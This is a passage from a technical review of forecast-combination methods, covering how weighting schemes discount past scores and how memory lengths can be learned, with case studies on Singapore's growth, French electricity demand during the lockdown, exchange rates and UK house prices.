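| AdaHedge | All quarters equally | 0.590 | 0.484 |
| Follow the leader | All quarters equally | 0.587 | 0.465 |

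AdaHedge uses exponential weights with a learning rate that it sets from its own past losses. Follow the leader gives all the weight to the network with the lowest total loss so far. Neither method discounts past losses. AdaHedge beat the simple average by 19% to 42% across the 16 combinations of network design and pool. The rolling window, the only method that discards old losses, beat the simple average by only 0.1% to 5%. Follow the leader did worse than the simple average in two of the 16 combinations.

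This result seems to contradict Zhao's simulations, in which relying on one forecaster was a mistake. The forecasters' errors probably explain the difference. Zhao's simulated forecasters make independent individual errors, so averaging cancels many of them. Networks built to the same design from the same data probably make similar errors, so averaging cancels few of them and dropping most of the pool loses little accuracy. The pool with varied settings also contains many poor networks. About 20% of them had such a heavy penalty on large coefficients that their forecasts collapsed to nearly zero.

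The networks' parameters also stayed fixed throughout the test, so their old results remained relevant, whereas a human forecaster's might not. It is still surprising that 48 quarters were enough to choose among 1,000 networks. The paper proves that follow the leader's expected regret stays bounded if one model is clearly the best, but the bound is too loose to explain the result. For losses between 0 and 1, 1,000 models and an average lead of 0.1 for the best one, the simplest version of the bound is about 1,800, while regret over 48 quarters can't exceed 48. A few recession quarters with very large errors may have separated the networks early, in which case the gains depend on those few quarters.

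### Singapore's growth through the pandemic

In the doctoral thesis *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) estimated Singapore's growth in each quarter before the official figures came out. The test runs from the start of 2017 to mid-2023 and combines six models: three penalized regressions, two methods that first compress about 70 predictors into a few, and a neural network. The inverse-error weights count all past errors equally, while the exponential weights respond more strongly to recent ones. The table shows mean squared errors.

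| Method | All 26 quarters | 2017–2019 | 2020 | 2021 to mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.671 | 0.412 | 3.852 | 2.309 |
| Inverse of past error | 1.427 | 0.362 | 2.052 | 2.456 |
| Exponential weights | 1.043 | 0.278 | 0.372 | 2.229 |

Exponential weights reduced the squared error by 38% overall, and about 85% of that improvement came from the four quarters of 2020. If the weights did adapt this well to the pandemic, that would be a strong argument for discounting past scores.

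However, the weights appear to use information that nobody had at the time. In the thesis's formulas, each quarter's weights depend on losses up to and including that quarter. The reported weights are consistent with this. In the first quarter of 2017, when there were no past errors, one regression model already had 31% of the weight and another had 9%. The weights of the two models that did worst in 2020 fell to zero in the second quarter of that year, when the pandemic hit.

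A real forecaster would have had to use the previous quarter's weights, which gave those two models 83% of the total, compared with 33% under equal weights. So the exponential weights would probably have done worse than the simple average in the quarter that mattered most, and the reported gain isn't evidence for discounting.

The gain would be hard to credit to discounting in any case. Attolico gives two formulas for the exponential weights, only one of which includes a decay factor. The scheme also switches between several learning rates based on their results, so either decay or a change of learning rate could explain why the failed models regained some weight by the end of 2020.

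### When past results are worth using

The gain over equal weights depends on the size of the skill differences and the number of forecasters. The table shows how much inverse-error weights with the 60-period window reduced squared error compared with the simple average in two of Zhao's simulations, each with a single abrupt change.

| Range of individual error variances | 5 forecasters | 30 forecasters |
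|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 to 6.5 | 8.9% | 2.9% |

Weighting by past scores can help more when forecasters differ more in skill, but less when there are more of them, because the simple average already cancels most of their individual errors. With the wider range of skill, individual errors make up about 40% of the simple average's error variance with 5 forecasters but only 10% with 30. The rest comes from the common shock, which no weights can remove. Even perfect weights for the 30 forecasters would reduce the error variance by only about 5%.

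A large pool also means more weights to estimate. When Zhao used the AFTER methods to weight 30 equally good forecasters, the squared error could be five to ten times that of the simple average. Large pools do well when something reduces the number of weights that matter, such as Zhao's five groups, or when many members are clearly bad, as in the US growth study. Equal weights are particularly robust when the forecasters are similarly accurate or nobody knows how accurate they are, as *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* notes for forecasts of stock returns.

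The number of scores is a better measure of a record's length than the number of years. The 12 quarters in the revenue study give each analyst at most 12 scores, about one for every weight in the Cisco example. The influenza models forecast up to four weeks ahead for 11 areas, so each could collect 44 scores a week. Those scores overlap heavily, but a few months of them were enough for weekly weights to beat equal ones in all seven seasons. Quarterly surveys of economists produce scores far more slowly, and their gains are small and mostly limited to the next quarter.

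The case for discounting past scores is narrower than the case for unequal weights. In the simulations, a shorter memory helped only after forecasters' skill changed abruptly, and then only slightly. In the revenue data, the hit rate was lower at λ = 1 than with no decay for 18 of the 23 companies, and higher only for ADP. The evidence is more favorable for forecasts that are scored frequently, such as those of exchange rates and electricity demand, where there is enough data to discount some of it and still estimate the weights.

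## Can the memory length be learned from the data?

Most of the experiments so far tried several discount factors and reported which one did best, but a forecaster cannot know that in advance. One way to avoid choosing a single factor is to run the weighting scheme in parallel with several different ones. The resulting combined forecasts can then be treated as forecasters and weighted by the usual rules, based on their own past scores.

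### A pool of memory lengths

Suppose a scheme with a long memory gives forecasters A, B and C weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one with a short memory gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the schemes' own records give the long memory a weight of 0.7 and the short one 0.3, the final weights are 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20. The combined forecast is still a weighted average of the original forecasts, and the second round of weighting only sets how much recent results count.

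The pool needs only a few memory lengths. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the memory length in periods. In the earlier example of drifting skill, the error variance due to luck is roughly proportional to 1/h, and the error variance due to lag is roughly proportional to h. A memory that is r times too long or too short raises their sum by a factor of (r + 1/r)/2. If each length in the pool is double the one before, some length is always within a factor of √2 of the best, and the sum is at most about 6% above its minimum. Nine lengths cover the range from 20 to 5,000 periods.

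If the second round of weighting uses the log score, a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, it is Bayesian averaging over memory lengths, which assumes that one of them is right throughout. Discounting their past scores removes that assumption but requires choosing a discount factor for this second round.

### Layers of discounting

Bernaciak and Griffin built their loss discounting framework on this idea. Its bottom layer holds the original forecasters. The next layer holds one combination of them for each discount factor in a fixed grid, and each combination weights them by their discounted scores. Every further layer combines the members of the layer below it in the same way. The user can choose any score.

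Each layer turns scores into weights with either softmax or argmax. Softmax is the exponential rule with a learning rate of 1, so every forecaster keeps some weight. Argmax gives all the weight to the forecaster with the best discounted score. Dynamic Model Averaging is the version with a single softmax layer.

The user still has to choose the discount factor for the top layer, however many layers there are. Each added layer makes that choice matter less, because a forecaster's weight in one layer is an average of its weights in the layer below, and averaging brings the weights from different discount factors closer together. Bernaciak and Griffin prove that if every layer uses softmax, the weights converge to the same values as layers are added, whatever the top factor is. Those values still depend on the score, the learning rate and the grid of discount factors. Bernaciak and Griffin's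 grid has 12 factors from 0.001 to 1, and nine of them are 0.9 or lower, giving memories of ten periods or less.

Their simulation suits short memories very well. The series runs for 2,001 periods, and its level jumps between −1, 0 and 1, staying at each value for 10 to 400 periods. Each of 20 forecasters assumes a fixed level between −2 and 2, so none of them is right for long. The noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so a forecaster whose level is off by 1 loses about 5.6 per period on the log score, and one outcome is usually enough to show the mistake. By comparison, a forecaster whose hit rate is 5 percentage points lower gets only 0.05 fewer hits per period.

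Bernaciak and Griffin score each method by the average log of the probability density it gave to the outcome, so higher is better. Bayesian model averaging, which never discounts, scored −4.34 because it settled early on one forecaster. A single layer of discounting scored −0.50 with a factor of 0.5, chosen on the first 250 periods. Two softmax layers, with the top factor chosen the same way, scored −0.42, which means they put about 8% more density on the outcome than the single layer did, on average. Always following the forecaster with the nearest level would have scored about −0.30, so the second layer closed roughly 40% of the gap between that score and the single layer's.

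The next table shows how the average log score depends on the one factor that the user has to choose.

| Discount factor chosen by the user | One layer | Two softmax layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.49 |
| 0.95 | −0.70 | −0.43 |
| 0.9 | −0.63 | −0.42 |
| 0.8 | −0.54 | −0.42 |
| 0.7 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| 0.6 | −0.49 | −0.42 |

With two layers, any top factor from 0.6 to 0.95 gave nearly the same result, while the single layer's result depended heavily on its factor. A top factor of 1 (first row) corresponds to learning one fixed memory length. It scored −0.49, the same as the best single layer in the table, so learning a constant memory from the data was as good as knowing it. The rest of the gain came from letting the memory change. With a top factor below 1, the average factor in the first layer stayed close to 1 in stable stretches and fell toward 0 after a jump. With a top factor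 of 1, it stayed around 0.6.

In the first row, a single layer with a factor of 1 scored −0.80, although it should be equivalent to Bayesian averaging, which scored −4.34. The difference probably comes from the constant of 10⁻²⁰ that Bernaciak and Griffin add to the weights, which again has a much larger effect than its size suggests.

### Exchange rates and inflation

Bernaciak and Griffin then forecast the monthly movements of nine currencies against the dollar. They set aside the first ten years, which left 242 months for the test. The forecasters were versions of one regression model that differed in the economic variables they used and in how strongly they pulled coefficients toward zero. There were two pools of forecasters, one with 32 versions and one with 2,048. The table shows the average log score for all nine currencies together.

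| Method | 32 models | 2,048 models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 21.71 | 20.82 |
| Bayesian averaging, no discounting | not reported | 21.91 |
| One layer, best factor in hindsight | 22.11 | 22.22 |
| Two softmax layers, top factor of 1 | 22.04 | 22.17 |
| Two softmax layers, best top factor in hindsight | 22.16 | 22.37 |
| Softmax layers added until the weights settle | 22.13 | 22.35 |

This is one of the better results for discounting, which beat both the simple average and the undiscounted version. The second layer added less, raising the score by 0.05 in the small pool and 0.15 in the large one, or about 0.006 and 0.017 per currency. As in the simulation, looking for one fixed memory did slightly worse than the best single layer, and only a discounted top layer did better. The improvement doesn't depend on hindsight, at least in the small pool, where a top factor chosen on the first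 ten years scored 22.15. But Bernaciak and Griffin don't report standard errors for these differences.

Log scores also reward a forecast for getting the uncertainty right, and that may explain part of the gain. In the large pool, a model that predicts no change in exchange rates scored 21.77, almost the same as the best of the 2,048 models in hindsight (21.78), so there was little to gain from predicting the direction of change. Averaging over several memory lengths spreads weight across more models when volatility rises, which widens the combined forecast.

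Argmax did worse. When both layers use argmax, the scheme follows one model at a time and learns which discount factor to use for picking it. In the large pool, the best version of this scheme scored 21.80, slightly below the 21.85 that a single argmax layer reached with a fixed factor of 0.95. In the small pool, the two scored almost the same. Averaging the memory lengths seems to be much safer than picking one.

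Bernaciak and Griffin use quarterly US inflation to show the limits of their method. They combined forecasts from four regression models over a test of 100 quarters. Summed over the test, the best two-layer version scored −2.29, against −2.40 for a single layer, −2.97 for no discounting and −2.48 for the best of the four models. These differences are negligible. Averaging the two models with the best recent scores gave −0.87. Bayesian predictive synthesis, a much more flexible method, scored 6.10, which is about 9% more density per quarter than the two-layer version.

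Bernaciak and Griffin identify two weaknesses of discounted weighting. The weights sometimes put too much on one model just before it did badly. In some periods, all four models were off in the same direction, and a weighted average cannot correct this because it always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. Forecasts from Bayesian predictive synthesis can fall outside that range, and on six dates its central forecast was higher than those of all four models.

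### Discounting a regression instead of the scores

*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* presents a method, MELO, that pools memory lengths and can also correct shared errors. It works in three steps:

1. For each of 16 discount factors, regress past outcomes on the past forecasts and a constant, giving old squared errors less weight. Each regression then turns today's forecasts into one corrected forecast.
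2. Put the 16 corrected forecasts into a pool with the original ones.
3. Weight the members of the pool by a running total. Each period, a member's total changes by 2 × (combined forecast − outcome) × (combined forecast − member's forecast).

The MLpol weighting rule has no learning rate to set. If the combined forecast is 60 and the outcome is 55, a member who forecast 57 gains 30 points and one who forecast 62 loses 20. Members whose running totals are negative get no weight.

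MELO applies forgetting inside the regressions rather than discounting scores directly, and the totals in step 3 count every period equally. The regression weights can be negative and need not sum to one, and the constant can shift all the forecasts up or down together.

The researchers prove a bound on the total squared error of a regression with a single memory length h. It compares the regression with any sequence of regression weights that changes over time:

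loss of the regression ≤ loss of the sequence + C₁dT/h + C₂hP + smaller terms.

Here T is the number of periods, d is the number of coefficients (one per forecaster plus the constant), P is the total distance the weights in the sequence travel, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The term with dT/h is the loss from estimating d coefficients with roughly h periods of data, so it shrinks as memory grows. The term with hP is the loss from lag, which grows with memory because the regression keeps using outdated data for about h periods after the best weights move.

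The sum of the two terms is smallest when the memory h is of order √(dT/P), and it is then of order √(dTP). Quadrupling the movement P halves the best memory. If the weights move at a steady pace, P grows in proportion to T, so the best memory doesn't depend on the length of the record. If they don't move, the longest memory is best. The formula can't be used directly because nobody knows P in advance, which is the reason for running many memory lengths at once.

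### French electricity demand during the lockdown

The main test used the average daily electricity load in France. The researchers trained seven forecasting models on data from 2012–2018, froze them, and combined their forecasts day by day from January 2019 to mid-January 2021. This period includes the first COVID-19 lockdown, which lasted 56 days in the spring of 2020. All methods used the actual temperature of the day being forecast, so the errors are smaller than a real operator's would be. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in megawatts.

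| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown | After lockdown | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the seven models | 946.6 | 3,201.3 | 1,076.2 | 1,298.3 |
| MLpol on the seven forecasts alone | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
| One regression, best factor in hindsight (0.9986) | 657.9 | 1,168.3 | 585.4 | 687.5 |
| Best factor for each period in hindsight | 656.2 | 998.8 | 573.6 | 662.8 |
| MLpol on the 16 corrected forecasts | 653.9 | 1,073.6 | 584.1 | 673.2 |
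| MELO | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |

MELO's error was 35% lower than that of MLpol on the original forecasts, but a single regression with a well-chosen memory provides 91% of that improvement. The pool's error is 31.7 MW, or 4.6%, lower than the single regression's, and the researchers' 95% interval for that difference runs from −2.5 to 56.7 MW. About half of the difference comes from keeping the original forecasts in the pool, which helped before the lockdown.

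The best factor was 0.9990 before the lockdown, 0.9773 during it and 0.9997 afterward, which are nominal memories of about 1,000, 44 and 3,400 days. By the √(dT/P) formula, the 23-fold drop in memory at the lockdown would mean the best weights were moving more than 500 times as fast. But these estimates are rough, because the error changes little near each minimum. During the lockdown, every factor from 0.95 to 0.993 gave an error between 999 and 1,056 MW. Over the whole test, every factor below 1 gave an error within 10% of the lowest.

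The factors don't translate neatly into days of memory either. With a factor of 0.9998, an error keeps 86% of its weight after 746 days. Yet the regression with that factor had an error of 729.5 MW, against 1,163.2 MW for a factor of exactly 1, which forgets nothing. The software also adds a small assumed drift to each regression every day, in proportion to 1 − γ, so a factor of 1 gets none. This drift probably accounts for much of the adaptation when the memory is long. It acts like the small constant in Dynamic Model Averaging, and the researchers warn against taking the nominal memories literally.

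The pool shifted toward short memories quickly enough. During the lockdown, the corrected forecasts held 88% of the weight on average, and those with factors below 0.99 held 44%. Because the running totals are never discounted, the bound for MELO only compares it with the best single memory over the whole record, so it doesn't guarantee such a shift. The totals could still adjust because the original models' errors were several times larger than before, so a few days outweighed many months. After a milder change, undiscounted totals would adjust far more slowly.

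On two other datasets, MELO barely improved on MLpol with the original forecasts, reducing the error by 0.30% for temperatures at weather stations and 0.24% for food delivery times. The researchers point to the similarity of the forecasters' errors, which had average correlations of 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.43 for electricity. If all forecasters make the same error, a regression on their forecasts can correct almost nothing except a constant bias. The researchers suggest expecting little improvement when the average correlation is above 0.95. Three datasets are too few to set such a threshold, and the two with small improvements also had no disruption like the lockdown. The electricity data do suggest that varied errors help without such a disruption, because MELO already reduced the error by 9.8% before the lockdown.

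### Priors, online tuning and change detection

Another approach is to give the decay rate a prior distribution and let the data update it. This works only if the model relates the data to the decay rate sensibly. Van Eijk and Ghosh's posterior for the rate, for example, mostly reflected their model's formula. The approach also assumes that a single rate applies to the whole record.

Catania and Nonejad use a grid version of this approach, which Dangl and Halling proposed. Their software makes a copy of each regression model for every forgetting factor in the grid and averages over all the copies by their past performance. This estimates how fast the coefficients inside the models should change, but the user still has to set the separate discount factor for the model weights. Yusupova and colleagues point out that the approach effectively assumes that the right forgetting factor is the same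 for every model and constant over time.

Another method gives each model its own forgetting factor and adjusts it after every forecast. It calculates how a slightly higher or lower factor would have changed the squared error, then moves the factor a small step in the direction that would have reduced the error. In a simulation of 1,000 periods with three abrupt changes, the factor dropped below 0.9 after the largest change and to about 0.95 after the others, then climbed back toward 1. When the coefficients drifted gradually, the typical factor settled within 0.01 of the true value.

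Those simulations had a very strong signal. In the ones with constant or abruptly changing coefficients, the predictors at first explained 95% of the variation in the outcome, so each error carried a lot of information about whether the coefficients were out of date. Past scores provide much less information for setting a discount factor. The method also needs a loss that changes smoothly, so it can't work with scores that only record whether a forecast was a hit.

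Yusupova and colleagues tested it on quarterly house prices in 13 UK regions, with forecasts from 1995 to 2017. The benchmark predicts each quarter's price growth from the previous quarter's. The table shows how much lower each method's mean squared error was than the benchmark's, averaged over the regions.

| Method | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Forgetting factor tuned continuously | 15% |
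| Grid of forgetting factors | 10% |
| No forgetting | 7% |
| Fixed factors of 0.99 | 6% |
| Fixed factors of 0.95 | 6% |

The tuned version beat the grid in eight regions, with a statistically significant difference in six, and the grid was significantly better in three. But the tuned version also replaced the usual model weights with ConfHedge, so it is unclear from this comparison which change helped. In eight of the 13 regions, never forgetting came within three percentage points of the tuned version. Much of the tuned version's average advantage over never forgetting comes from a few regions, above all East Anglia, where the error was 20% below the benchmark's with tuning and 32% above it without forgetting.

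A filter can also use the size of its recent errors to estimate how fast it should adapt. The MELO paper tests three such filters on the electricity data, tuning them on 2018 as it does its own method and pooling their outputs with the seven original forecasts. Their errors over the whole test were 680.5, 708.7 and 722.8 MW, against 655.8 MW for MELO. The filter with the largest error was run with three settings, and in two of them its estimated drift didn't rise during the lockdown.

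Change detection instead keeps a long memory until it detects a sudden shift in the scores, then drops or shrinks the old record. This assumes that changes are abrupt and large enough to notice, and the user must choose how much evidence should trigger a reset. Suppose a forecaster's hit rate falls from 60% to 50%. Even if you know the old rate exactly, the drop reaches two standard errors only after 100 new scores. By then, the new scores already carry 87% of the weight in a record discounted at γ = 0.98, so a reset would gain little.

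Large breaks are easier to detect, but fast detection doesn't guarantee better forecasts. One of the three filters on the electricity data assigns a probability to each of several adaptation speeds. Between March 14 and March 17, 2020, when the lockdown began, its probability for a medium speed rose from 20% to 53%. On its own, the filter did as well as MELO during the lockdown, but its error over the whole test was larger (690.5 MW).

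### What the extra layer costs

Learning the memory length from the data takes little computing time. MELO processed all 746 days with 23 pool members in under ten seconds. But learning it loses some accuracy, because the weights on the memory lengths are also noisy estimates.

The limits for exponential weights described earlier give an idea of how much learning the memory length could lose. Under the log score, a pool of 12 memory lengths with no discounting at the top loses at most ln 12 = 2.5 in total compared with the best of them, or about 0.001 per period over 2,001 periods. With a top discount factor of 0.8, the limit is 2.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.50 per period. Bernaciak and Griffin found gains of between 0.05 and 0.15 from the second layer, so this limit would allow the layer to lose several times what it gained. No theorem rules out such a loss, but their results are evidence that it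 usually doesn't happen.

For MELO, the limit grows with the square root of the number of pool members, so going from 7 to 23 members raises it by a factor of 1.8. This overstates the effect of the larger pool, because neighboring memory lengths give nearly the same forecasts and it matters little which of them gets the weight. If five neighbors perform about equally well, a refined bound replaces √23 = 4.8 with √(23/5) = 2.1.

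The similarity of the forecasts also makes the best memory length hard to find. For the earlier pair of forecasters with error variances of 1 and 1.2, the combined variance was 0.600 at γ = 0.8 and 0.548 at γ = 0.99. That gap takes about 200 scores to reach two standard errors. The gap between γ = 0.98 and γ = 0.99 is only 0.003 and takes about 1,100 scores to do so. The data can therefore rule out a bad memory length fairly soon but not pick the best one, though picking it would reduce the error by only 0.5%.

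A quarterly survey produces 200 scores in 50 years, so its users can learn almost nothing about the right memory length from their own record. Pooling the evidence over several target variables would help if their forecasters change at similar speeds. Otherwise the combined forecast depends mainly on the starting weights, so it would be sensible to put most of that weight on the simple average and the longest memories.

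With a fixed learning rate, a pool may give short memories more weight only because they flatten the forecasters' weights. Making each member of the pool a pair of a discount factor and a learning rate separates the two effects. Five factors and four rates make 20 members, which raises the undiscounted limit from ln 5 = 1.6 to ln 20 = 3.0. This increase is small with daily scores, but with a few dozen scores it could exceed any gain from the pool.
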